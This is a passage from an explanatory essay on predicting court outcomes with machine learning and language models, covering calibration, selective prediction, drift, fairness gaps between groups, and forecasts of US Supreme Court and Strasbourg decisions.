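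Both sides could therefore accept a lawyer using an unexplained forecast as one piece of advice among others, provided its accuracy on pending cases is known. But even a client who cares only about accuracy has reason to want an explanation. The welfare networks were right 99% of the time until the mix of cases changed, when their accuracy fell to 72–77%. Someone who knew which conditions the networks ignored could have foreseen the drop. An explanation can also help a client improve the case, for instance by finding a missing document, while a probability alone only helps the client decide whether to continue.

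### Combining learning with explicit rules

Hybrid systems are meant to provide both a forecast and legal grounds for it. In Branting and colleagues' approach, experts mark legally meaningful factors in a small sample of decisions. A program then finds similar passages in the other decisions, and a model predicts the outcome from the factors instead of the raw text. The user can see which factors the system found and dispute them.

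Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon rely more heavily on explicit rules. They built a decision tree for the right to a fair trial from the factors that the Strasbourg court considers. The user answers the questions at the ends of the branches, and the program works out the result, so a lawyer can inspect every step. Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can answer some of these questions authoritatively. For example, the parties may be disputing whether a defendant had adequate time to prepare. The tree can help a lawyer organise an argument, but it can't forecast the outcome unless it is given part of the decision.

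Both approaches need expert labour, which neural networks were supposed to reduce. Bench-Capon pointed out in 1993 that all earlier techniques required an expert to analyse the legal concept and a great deal of skilled work. An expert has to repeat much of this for each area of law and revise it when the law changes. Agreeing on what to mark is also slow. Namazov and colleagues needed four legal experts and twelve pilot decisions to settle their guidelines for judging rationales.

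Language models can now do part of this work. L4M, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses them to turn Chinese criminal statutes into logical formulas. As in LexGuard, opposing agents extract the facts, and a logic program, the solver, checks them against each statute.

In one case, a man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver retained the rules on repeat offenders and on confession, and found that the main offence carried at most three years. L4M proposed two years in prison, while the court had imposed one year and two months. Choosing a sentence within the statutory limit still required judgement.

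L4M chose statutes better than the language models it was compared with. Its F1 for the general rules, such as those on confession, was 0.35, against 0.24 for the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet. For the specific offences, its F1 was 0.75, against 0.70 for GPT-4o. But when the researchers added facts that should trigger additional rules, L4M found 56.25% of those rules, only slightly more than DeepSeek V3's 55.93%. The solver can only reason about facts that a language model has extracted, so it can't take a defendant's surrender into account if the model fails to extract it.

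L4M also covers only statutes, and its formulas suit conditions with numerical thresholds, such as a weight in grams. The condition "necessary in a democratic society" has no such threshold, so a program could apply it only after a person or a language model had decided whether a restriction was necessary, which is usually what the parties dispute.

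## Confidence, change over time and unequal errors

A company that uses an unexplained forecast to decide on a settlement needs to know how likely that forecast is to be right. The model's overall accuracy is only a rough guide, because the model may be much better at some kinds of cases than others and may have become less accurate since it was tested.

### What 80% confidence should mean

Classifiers output a probability with each label, and users tend to read it as the chance that the label is right. Calibration is the match between that probability and how often the label is right. If a model makes 100 predictions, each with 80% confidence, and 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A lawyer who passes the 80% on to clients will expect to be wrong one time in five but will be wrong more than one time in three.

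Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence, ten in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), and compute:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all predictions in the group) × |average confidence − share that were right|

If the same model also makes 100 predictions with 60% confidence and 62 are right, its ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2, or 8.5 points.

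A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In the German-language test cases of *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021), Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court dismissed 80% of the appeals. A program that gave every appeal an 80% chance of dismissal would have an ECE of almost zero, but it wouldn't distinguish strong appeals from weak ones.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, trained a hierarchical Legal-BERT on Strasbourg cases. It received the facts section and the articles the applicant had invoked, and predicted which of them the Court found violated. Its ECE was 23.8 points. They then used temperature scaling, which divides each score by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

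p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score / T))

They chose T = 5.5 on the development set. This turns a score of 5 into a probability of 71% instead of 99%, and the ECE fell to 3.0. The predicted labels stayed the same because dividing a score by a positive number never moves the probability across 50%. But the calibration only holds for similar documents. A model calibrated on facts sections may be badly overconfident when a lawyer gives it an application.

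Chatbots often show no probabilities, so users have to ask how confident the chatbot is. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often chatbots reached a wrong legal conclusion while rating their own confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. This happened in 31.7% of all cases with Meta AI, 15.0% with Perplexity and 6.7% with ChatGPT. These figures depend on accuracy as well as calibration. A chatbot that always reports 90% confidence and is wrong 10% of the time would score 10% on this measure despite being perfectly calibrated.

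### Declining uncertain cases

A system can leave the cases it is unsure about to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. Suppose a model has classified 1,000 cases:

| Cases the system decides | Number decided | Right | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 730 | 100% | 73% |
| Confidence of at least 70% | 500 | 430 | 50% | 86% |
| Confidence of at least 90% | 200 | 190 | 20% | 95% |

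*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) points out that calibrated confidence lets a company foresee the error rate, which gives it a principled basis for choosing the threshold.

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested selective prediction on LexGLUE's European Court of Human Rights cases. The systems predicted from the facts whether the court had found any violation. On 200 cases, half of them with a violation, Claude Opus 4.8 had an expected calibration error of 15.8 percentage points and GPT-5.5 had one of 20.5. In random pairs of one case with a violation and one without, Claude gave the case with a violation the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5 and 84% for a simple word-count model.

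Saka also had the language models score each paragraph and combined the scores with Bayes' rule, treating the paragraphs as independent evidence. The ECE rose to about 46 points with both models. In one case, national courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as too late, and the Strasbourg court found a violation. Claude gave the nine paragraphs probabilities of between 56% and 97%, but the formula combined them into a 12% chance of a violation. The formula starts from the 90% share of violations in the training data, so any paragraph scored below 90% lowers the probability of a violation. In this example it moved the probability away from the more common outcome, although Saka writes that it pulls probabilities towards that outcome.

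The headline result comes from the full set of 1,000 cases. A tuned system decided 14% of them, was right in 96.8% of those, and passed the other 86% to a human. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, presents this as automation that lawyers can trust. The figures are less impressive than they look:

- The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would be right that often without leaving any case to a human.
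- The system passed on 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong, but passing on 86% of cases at random would already catch about 86% of the errors.
- Saka wanted a guaranteed maximum error rate for each outcome. For predictions of "no violation", the system broke the limit in 46% of the trials.

Language models had scored only 200 of the cases, so this system probably used the word-count model.

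On the smaller sample, about 22% of the combined method's decisions were wrong, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Saka calls the combined method safer because it wrongly decided only 4.7% of all cases, compared with Claude's 7.3%, but it also decided only 21.5% of cases, compared with Claude's 50.6%. An error rate for selective prediction should be calculated as a share of the cases the system decided, because otherwise a system can improve its score just by deciding fewer cases.

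### When the judges disagree

Seven judges can rule unanimously or by four votes to three, but most datasets give both rulings the same label. Xu and colleagues extracted the votes from the Strasbourg judgments. About 7% of the 17,604 votes on individual articles were split. In seven-judge Chambers, around 60% of the split votes had only one dissenting judge.

Their model did much worse on contested questions, with an F1 of 53.7 on the 112 split votes in the test set and 69.3 on the 1,463 unanimous ones. Its confidence did not fall enough to match, so its ECE was higher on split votes (29.9 points against 23.3). Temperature scaling reduced these to 8.0 and 3.0 points. The low average ECE therefore understates the error on split votes, where a lawyer most needs a reliable estimate.

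The researchers also trained a model on empty texts, which could learn only how common each outcome was. On unanimous votes, the model that read the facts gave the correct outcome a higher probability than the empty-text model did. On split votes, it did slightly worse than the empty-text model on average. Among the split votes, how hard a case was for the model to predict was almost unrelated to how far the judges disagreed (r = −0.07), but most of these votes had a single dissenter, so the level of disagreement varied little.

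Xu and colleagues then compared the model's probabilities with the judges' votes. If six of seven judges find a violation, a perfect match would be a predicted probability of 86% for a violation. The average gap was 41.0 points on split votes and 25.1 on unanimous ones. Temperature scaling reduced the gap on split votes to 28.3 but raised the gap on unanimous votes to 37.2, because it lowered the model's confidence in all cases. Training on the vote shares instead of the outcomes hardly changed either gap, and F1 on split votes fell to 46.2.

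A single label is enough to record what the court decided, since a four-to-three ruling binds the state as much as a unanimous one. But it is a poor standard for judging whether a prediction was reasonable, because one changed vote would have reversed the four-to-three ruling. Vote shares are not probabilities either. Six firm votes nearly always win, so a six-to-one vote doesn't mean that the court would rule the other way one time in seven.

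It is also hard to predict which cases will divide the judges. Xu and colleagues found slightly more disagreement in cases against states with high democracy scores. They report the same for vulnerable applicants, but their test statistic of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 they give.

### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether language models answer contested questions consistently. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, usually on a panel of three. They used OpenAI's o1 to rewrite each decision as five paragraphs, three with the facts and one with the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then gave three models the same text 20 times and asked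 each time which party should win.

They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. A model should then always choose the most likely next token and give the same answer every time. The second column of the table shows how often at least one of the 20 answers named a different winner.

| Model | Questions with contradictory answers | Answers that agree with the court |
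|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies don't disclose enough to establish why the models contradict themselves. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. On many of the questions that GPT-4o and Gemini answered inconsistently, they departed from their usual answer only once or twice in 20 attempts. OpenAI's o1, which doesn't allow a temperature of zero, contradicted itself on 14 of 50 questions.

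The paper reports that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse. Its margins of error of about one point assume that each model's 10,000 answers are independent, but they are repeated answers to 500 questions. With 500 questions, the margin is about four points, so no model is clearly better or worse than chance. This is understandable because the questions divided the judges. The models agreed with one another much more often than they were correct, on 70 to 79% of answers. This may be because o1's summaries made one side look stronger.

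A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments. A lawyer who asks only once would see a competent argument, with no sign that the next attempt might favour the other side. Asking several times can reveal this inconsistency, but getting the same answer each time is weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude was by far the most consistent model but agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, so these rates can't be applied to current models.

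### Training on the past

Calibration and accuracy depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Temporal drift is the loss of accuracy when law, cases or wording change after the training period. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, measured it by training the same kind of model once on a random split and once on a chronological split. The table shows micro-F1 followed by macro-F1.

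| Documents and number of topics | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 | 89.3 / 87.5 | 80.4 / 75.3 |
| UK laws, 69 | 78.2 / 45.6 | 69.2 / 36.6 |
| EU laws, 20 | 86.8 / 76.5 | 79.3 / 64.4 |
| EU laws, 100 | 77.6 / 49.8 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| Biomedical articles, 16 | 86.5 / 75.9 | 86.0 / 74.9 |
| Biomedical articles, 112 | 71.9 / 48.2 | 68.6 / 47.1 |

The chronological split lowered micro-F1 on legislation by 7.5 to 9.2 points and macro-F1 by 9 to 12 points. Some of this drop may come from inflated scores on the random split rather than from drift. Legislators often renew or amend a law in nearly the same words, and a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

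Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, isolated the effect of age by splitting the training documents into an older half and a newer half. They also trained on all the documents, once in random order and once period by period. Training period by period can make a model forget what it learned from earlier periods. One remedy is LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The table shows micro-F1 on the same later documents.

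| Task | Older half | Recent half | All, random order | All, in order with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 78.3 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 83.7 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 67.3 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 74.5 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 72.2 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 59.3 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| Strasbourg, articles violated | 62.9 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Strasbourg, articles allegedly violated | 70.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 |

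Training on the recent half of the documents gave better scores on every task, by 1 to 5 points, but training on all the documents was better still, so old documents are worth keeping. Training in chronological order with LoRA added 3 to 4 points on UK laws and less on EU laws, and slightly lowered the Strasbourg scores. When Santosh and colleagues repeated the test over many successive periods, LoRA raised scores on all six tasks, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. For legislation, these gains are much smaller than the loss that Chalkidis and Søgaard measured, although the models differ.

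Other methods try to make the model ignore whatever is specific to a period. Santosh and colleagues conclude that these methods do worse than ordinary training, which is true for most tasks. But in the task of predicting which articles were violated, one method raised the average micro-F1 from 69.3 to 76.3 while macro-F1 fell from 51.4 to 48.7, so it probably improved predictions for common articles and worsened them for rare ones.

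Drift isn't always visible over a few years. Niklaus and colleagues found a drop of only about two points on Swiss appeals between 2017 and 2020. A landmark ruling can have a more abrupt effect, because the court may then decide nearly identical facts differently. Averages over thousands of cases could easily hide this effect, and Santosh and colleagues note that pairs of such cases are hard to find for testing it.

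### Who gets the errors

Models trained in the ordinary way do worst on rare labels. For the rarer half of the 69 topics in UK law, Chalkidis and Søgaard found a macro-F1 of only 17.0. Spectral decoupling, which penalises extreme scores during training, raised it to 57.2. On the rarer half of the EU topics, showing the model more examples of them raised macro-F1 from 19.4 to 45.4, more than any of the complicated methods in their main comparison. Group DRO, which is meant to give more weight to whatever the model handles worst, lowered the score instead, to 4.9, because the weights of rare topics shrank to almost nothing.

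Errors can also differ between groups of people. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, compared macro-F1 between groups on data from four jurisdictions.

| Task | Groups compared | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, articles violated | Respondent state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Other states, 48.7 |
| | Applicant's gender | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 |
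| | Applicant's age | Middle group, 59.7 | 35 or younger, 46.2 |
| US Supreme Court, topic | Type of respondent | Organisations, 81.1 | Persons, 74.9 |
| Switzerland, appeal approved or dismissed | Legal area | Penal law, 83.4 | Public law, 56.9 |
| | Language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 |
| China, length of sentence in six ranges | Defendant's gender | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 |
| | Region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |

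The size of the largest Strasbourg gap is uncertain. The reported figure is 21.5 points, but another table in the same paper implies scores of about 61.5 and 44.9 for the two groups of states, a gap of about 17 points. The two groups also faced different kinds of cases. The label the model predicted worst accounted for 57% of the test cases against the other states but only 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states.

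A shortage of training cases explains only some of the differences. The smallest group had the lowest score for four of the ten characteristics studied. Women brought far fewer of the Strasbourg cases than men, but the model did better on the women's cases.

Chalkidis and colleagues call a model fair if it performs equally well for every group, which is a narrow test. The Chinese scores for men and women are almost equal, but they would also be equal if the courts punished one group more harshly and the model reproduced this. They would even look equal if the model predicted sentences that were too long for one group and too short for the other.

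None of the five methods tested for reducing the gaps worked consistently. All five raised the lower Strasbourg score for respondent states, from 44.9 to between 47.9 and 49.8. For the Swiss languages, group DRO raised the lowest score from 65.0 to 69.9. But for the Swiss legal areas, it narrowed the gaps by making the model worse, lowering the average from 69.4 to 57.5 and the lowest score from 56.9 to 52.6. Adversarial training, aimed here at the group instead of at shortcuts, cut the average score for types of US respondent from 75.1 to 56.9. With such methods, the lowest score is worth checking as well as the gap.

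#### Swiss appeals by language and legal area

Niklaus and colleagues collected the Swiss data, which consist of 85,268 Federal Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2020 (49,882 in German, 31,094 in French and 4,292 in Italian). They left out inadmissible appeals and those with mixed results. The models received the facts section of each decision and predicted whether the court had approved or dismissed the appeal, so the task is outcome-based categorisation.

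Always predicting "dismissed" gave a micro-F1 of 80.3 on the German cases, higher than the 77.1 of the best model, a hierarchical BERT. But the model had a much higher macro-F1, 68.5 against 44.5. Its macro-F1 was 70.2 in French but only 57.1 in Italian, and a shortage of Italian training cases seemed an obvious reason.

*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) suggests that this was only a small part of the problem. The Italian score rose from 57.1 to 68.2 with no additional cases, apparently because of a correction to how the software padded short documents. Adding machine translations of the German and French cases raised it to 71.9. A single model trained on all three languages and the translations reached 72.3, and the gap between the best and worst language shrank from 13.1 points to 2.0.

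The gap between legal areas was much harder to close. In the first Swiss study, the hierarchical model scored 82.6 on German-language penal cases and 53.7 on public law. In the follow-up, a model trained on all areas and languages scored 83.1 and 58.4. Legal experts told the researchers that Swiss penal case law is more uniform, with fewer surprising judgments. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the lower scores on public law, which had the most cases.

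Leakage is another possible cause. Court clerks estimated that drafting the facts takes about 45% of the time spent on a penal decision, compared with about 10% in other areas. The more detailed penal facts may therefore reveal more about the outcome. A test on the lower courts' decisions, which exist before the appeal, could show how much of the penal score depends on the Supreme Court's own wording.

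## Forecasts of cases not yet decided

Most of the scores so far come from cases that courts had already decided when researchers ran their tests. For a real forecast, the input must be fixed before the decision, and the model must have learned nothing from later text. Someone must also record the prediction before the court rules, so that nobody can adjust the method or drop the failures afterwards. The score also needs a simple baseline.

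For the US Supreme Court, the usual baseline is to predict that the petitioner wins every case. The petitioner is the party that lost in the lower court and asked for review. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts petitioners' historical success rate at 66% or more. The Court chooses its own cases and has little to gain from taking one to confirm that the lower court was right. A model that picks the winner 70% of the time therefore improves little on the baseline.

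Forecasters also need to agree in advance on what counts as a correct answer. The Economist's question *In Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections, will the Supreme Court* (2025), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, was whether the Court would allow a group of voters and candidates to challenge Illinois's practice of counting ballots that arrive after election day. The question opened on 2 October 2025 and closed on 14 January 2026. Under its rules, the answer would be "No" if the Court did not decide the case that term.

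The Economist also ran a contest on Good Judgment Open, the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, in which people competed with language models on several cases. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) asked three commercial legal platforms to simulate the decision in a single pending case. Such tests collect predictions before the decision, as they should, but are too small to measure accuracy. A coin toss predicts one case correctly half the time. Over ten cases, a forecaster with a long-run accuracy of 65% will beat one with an accuracy of 75% more than a fifth of the time.

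### JURI SAYS

Medvedeva and colleagues built JURI SAYS, a website that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It uses the summaries that the Court publishes when it communicates a complaint to the government. These summaries lack the later wording that helped raise the score from 0.64 to 0.92 in their 2021 comparison.

According to *JURI SAYS*, a review by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, the system downloads new documents every month and trains a linear SVM on word sequences from all cases up to the previous month. It then predicts the outcomes of the current month's cases and highlights the sentences most closely linked to a violation or a non-violation.

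JURI SAYS at first predicted 75% of cases correctly, and later 65 to 68% of a smaller set. The later figures are close to the accuracy of the hierarchical BERT in the 2021 comparison when it was given the same kind of summary, and that accuracy was only seven points higher than always answering "violation" would achieve. COHUBICOL also notes that accuracy varies a lot from month to month. The developers trained the model on equal numbers of violations and non-violations and apparently tested it the same way, while the website's scores are for the real mix of outcomes. A score of 75% would be more impressive on a balanced set, where guessing is right only half the time.

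The site shows a prediction only after the Court has published its judgment, so applicants can't look up a forecast while they wait. The same software could predict pending cases, but those forecasts would cover only the minority of complaints that the Court communicates. People who are still deciding whether to apply have no summary to enter. After the Court communicates a complaint, a forecast could help the applicant decide whether to accept a settlement.

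### Supreme Court forecasts before language models

Ruger and colleagues tested a program against legal experts at predicting U.S. Supreme Court decisions in the term that began in October 2002, a contest recounted in *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026). The program used only six features of each case, such as the court it came from, the type of petitioner and the area of law. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields. Both sides made their predictions before oral argument, when the justices question the lawyers.

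The program correctly predicted the winner in 75% of cases, and the individual experts did so in 59%. Combining the experts' predictions by vote in each case raised their accuracy to 66%. The program and the experts were about equally accurate in predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67 to 68%.

In 2017, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman tested a model on US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, they trained it only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes. However, the cases had already been decided, and the model's features included the decision date, which a forecaster would not have. That date can help the model because a divided Court may take longer to decide.

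Stiglitz adapted both methods to the 2024 term, which ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025. With only the facts known at the time of oral argument, neither method's predictions of the winner were more accurate than a rule that the Court always reverses the lower court, which is roughly equivalent to a win for the petitioner. With its full set of features, Katz and colleagues' method was right in 75% of cases, two percentage points above that rule. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for that term.

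| Forecaster | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65 | 73 |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68 | 72 |
| Katz and colleagues' method, with facts known at argument | 68 | 73 |
| Stiglitz's model, without oral argument | 70 | 71 |
| Stiglitz's model | 74 | 82 |
| Human aggregate | 80 | 76 |

The aggregated human forecasts come from FantasySCOTUS, a game in which followers of the U.S. Supreme Court predict its decisions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez! The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS* (2025), the game started in 2009 and has attracted thousands of players.

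### Stiglitz's model

Stiglitz's data cover about a thousand cases and nine thousand votes from the 2010 to 2024 terms. For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript. Language models then extracted features from these documents, such as the legal issue, the consequences of each possible rule, how often each justice questioned each side, and who interrupted whom. The input excludes press commentary and the date of the decision.

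The forecasting model is Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned with LoRA on the terms from 2010 to 2023. It estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse in each case. Stiglitz ran it several times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results.

To forecast the winner from the nine probabilities, a program simulates the nine votes 10,000 times and counts how often at least five justices vote to reverse. The simulation has to account for justices who tend to vote together. Suppose each justice has a 60% probability of voting to reverse. A majority would then reverse 73% of the time if the votes were independent, but only 60% of the time if the justices always voted as a bloc. Stiglitz used earlier cases to estimate how strongly the justices' votes are correlated.

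#### Was it a real forecast?

Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, so its original training can't have included the outcomes. The fine-tuning data also stop before that term. But Stiglitz used "frontier" language models to extract the features, and these may have been trained on news about the decisions. If so, they could have described the stakes of a case in a way that favoured the actual winner. Repeating the extraction with a model from before October 2024 would show whether this happened.

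Stiglitz also ran the test after the outcomes were known. Small choices can greatly affect the results of such work. In an early experiment, correcting badly formatted training data raised accuracy by two to four points. Stiglitz has since posted live forecasts for the 2025 term, which are a stricter test, but the April 2026 paper appeared too early to include their scores.

#### A lead of five cases

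The test covers 56 cases. The model was right in 46 of them, and always predicting reversal would have been right in 41. For an accuracy of 82% on 56 cases, the standard 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) = 0.10

The model's long-run accuracy could therefore plausibly be from 72% to 92%, which includes both the baseline's 73% and the human aggregate's 76%.

A case-by-case comparison shows that the model differed from the baseline only when it predicted that the Court would affirm, or uphold, the lower court's ruling. It did so in nine cases and was right in seven, which accounts for its five-case lead. If those nine predictions had been coin tosses, at least seven would have been right about 9% of the time. The result is promising, but one term is too little data to rule out luck.

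The model's lead over the human aggregate is even smaller. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by how the justices divided, and the model was right in 44 of those and the humans in 42. This supports the conclusion that the model was about as good as the crowd at picking winners, with less information, but not the claim that it "outperforms" people. People were clearly better at predicting individual votes, although they could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the decision.

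Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about four terms of this size. By then, a justice may have retired, and the patterns learned from the old Court may no longer hold.

The model also missed eight of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, which was the less common outcome. Six of the 15 were unanimous, and the model correctly predicted only one of those. The five it missed include the challenge to the law that threatened to ban TikTok. When the features did not clearly favour either outcome, the model tended to predict reversal. This is sensible for accuracy, because reversals are more common, but it makes the model least useful to a party defending a ruling.

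#### How good are the probabilities?

For the votes, the model's expected calibration error was 5.8 points, which is low for a task this uncertain. Stiglitz also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the vote goes that way and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a program that always predicts reversal with certainty. That baseline is too easy to beat, because it is wrong about a third of the time and is just as certain when it is wrong. A program that gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23. For cases, the model scored 0.16, while a constant forecast at that term's reversal rate of 73% would score about 0.20. The model's probabilities carry information about individual cases,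 but much less than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. There were roughly 14 such cases, judging from the reported distribution of probabilities. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 14 right about one time in ten.

#### What the oral argument adds

Stiglitz trained a second version without the oral argument to measure how much the argument helped. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% for votes and from 82% to 71% for cases. This version predicted that the Court would affirm in seven cases and was right in three, so it did slightly worse than always predicting reversal.

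The effect of including the oral argument differed greatly between justices. The model predicted Justice Gorsuch's votes correctly about 55% of the time without the argument and 70% with it. Accuracy also rose by ten percentage points or more for Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, but it hardly changed for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The justices' questions may only reveal what they already think, so these results don't show that arguments change their minds.

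A forecast's usefulness depends on when it can be made. A company deciding whether to appeal to the Supreme Court has no oral argument transcript to give the model. At that stage, Stiglitz's method was no better at picking the winner than assuming the Court would reverse. After the argument, the parties have already paid for most of the legal work, but a forecast can still help them prepare for the ruling or negotiate.

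Oral argument can also mislead forecasters. Feldman describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of location records from all phones near a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The justices later ruled 6–3 that obtaining Okello Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, a result one account called "somewhat surprising".

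### Four language models on the 2025 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term began, so their training can't have included the decisions. Testing every case also avoids a weakness of contests about headline cases, where the justices' politics often matter most.

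The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well. But Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy on votes reflected the justices' ideological alignment. The Court has six conservative and three liberal justices, and a model can get many votes right by predicting that each group will vote together.

A model can predict most justices' votes correctly without being able to tell which cases will divide them. Suppose the Court decides ten cases unanimously and ten by 6–3 along ideological lines, and a model picks the right winner every time but always predicts an ideological 6–3 split. It gets all 90 votes right in the divided cases and 60 of 90 in the unanimous ones, or 83% overall.

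The four models all predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Stiglitz's model also had trouble with some cases of this kind. It predicted a reversal in *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, an immigration case in which the justices agreed unanimously that the courts could not review the government's decision. Of the 54 decisions in that term's breakdown, 23 were unanimous and only nine were 6–3.

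Most litigants care only who wins, so it doesn't harm them if a model misses two votes in a unanimous case. Naming the wrong winner is worse, and Feldman points out that a model can do this even when it gets most of the votes in a case right, if it misjudges the justices who decide the majority. A lawyer writing a brief may care more about those justices than about the overall forecast, and a model that relies on how the justices usually align is least helpful when one of them might break with that pattern.

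With only 56 signed decisions in the 2025 term, small differences in accuracy between the four models would be weak evidence that one is better than another. The models also date from 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these were specialised systems, and general-purpose models were about six months behind. Newer systems may therefore do better on court cases than the four models did, but success on a broad mix of questions doesn't show how well they predict the decisions of nine particular judges.

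### Testing language models on past cases

Waiting for a court to decide is slow, so researchers often backtest, which means testing a method on past events as if they had not yet happened. This can work well for a model trained only on earlier court records, but a general-purpose language model's training data may include the outcome. This resembles the problem of memorised benchmark items but is harder to avoid, because a single news report in the training data is enough to reveal the outcome.

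Stiglitz mentions a study in which Haim and colleagues prompted several models to predict the outcomes of cases from the 2023 term. The models were right in 76 to 82% of them, slightly below the human crowd. This resembles Stiglitz's own result, but the term ended in the summer of 2024, and any model trained on later text could have learned the rulings.

#### Recall in place of prediction

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) gives evidence of how large the effect can be. Ten models from 2026 each received a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no legal question from each of 110 past Supreme Court cases, all with a dissent. Their answers matched the Court's in 90.9% of cases on average, and Claude Opus 5's matched in 96.7%. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched in 57.3%.

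Zheng and colleagues attribute this result to recall. They are very likely right, since the human aggregate reached only 76% in the 2024 term despite having much more information and many easier, unanimous cases. The wording of the questions may also have helped, because the researchers revised them after the decisions so that the majority and the dissent gave opposite answers.

The study mainly tested whether models can use a judge's legal philosophy. The models read each justice's earlier opinions and rated them on 14 scales, for example on whether law depends on moral principles or only on enacted rules. They then received this profile without the justice's name and predicted how the justice had answered the question in a later case. They did this twice for each case, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. A model without a profile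 gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time.

With the profiles, average accuracy rose from 50% to 61.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. Accuracy for the dissenters rose from 9.1% to 40.6%, while accuracy for the majority authors fell from 90.9% to 82.9%. Average accuracy still rose by about 10 points without the scale closest to political ideology, although the other 13 scales may also reveal whether a justice is liberal or conservative.

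The profiles clearly contain useful information, but the 11.7-point gain may not carry over to pending cases. A model that has memorized a conservative victory can infer from a justice's liberal profile that the justice dissented, but a pending case has no result to memorize. Even with the profiles, the models still gave the Court's answer for most of the dissenters.

#### Leaks that the model does not mention

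In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested whether a model can follow an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to predict the outcomes of 98 Supreme Court cases decided from 2022 to 2026, the salaries of 152 basketball players, and the ranking of shares during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

One study split the model's stated reasons into individual claims and checked when each claim had become public. It estimated each claim's influence on the prediction by adding the claims in random orders and measuring how the prediction changed. The leakage rate is the share of this influence that came from claims too recent for the forecaster to have known.

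The researchers compared a plain prompt, a prompt with a date limit, and a system called TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC searches for documents from before that limit, removes claims that fail a date check, and bases its prediction on the rest.

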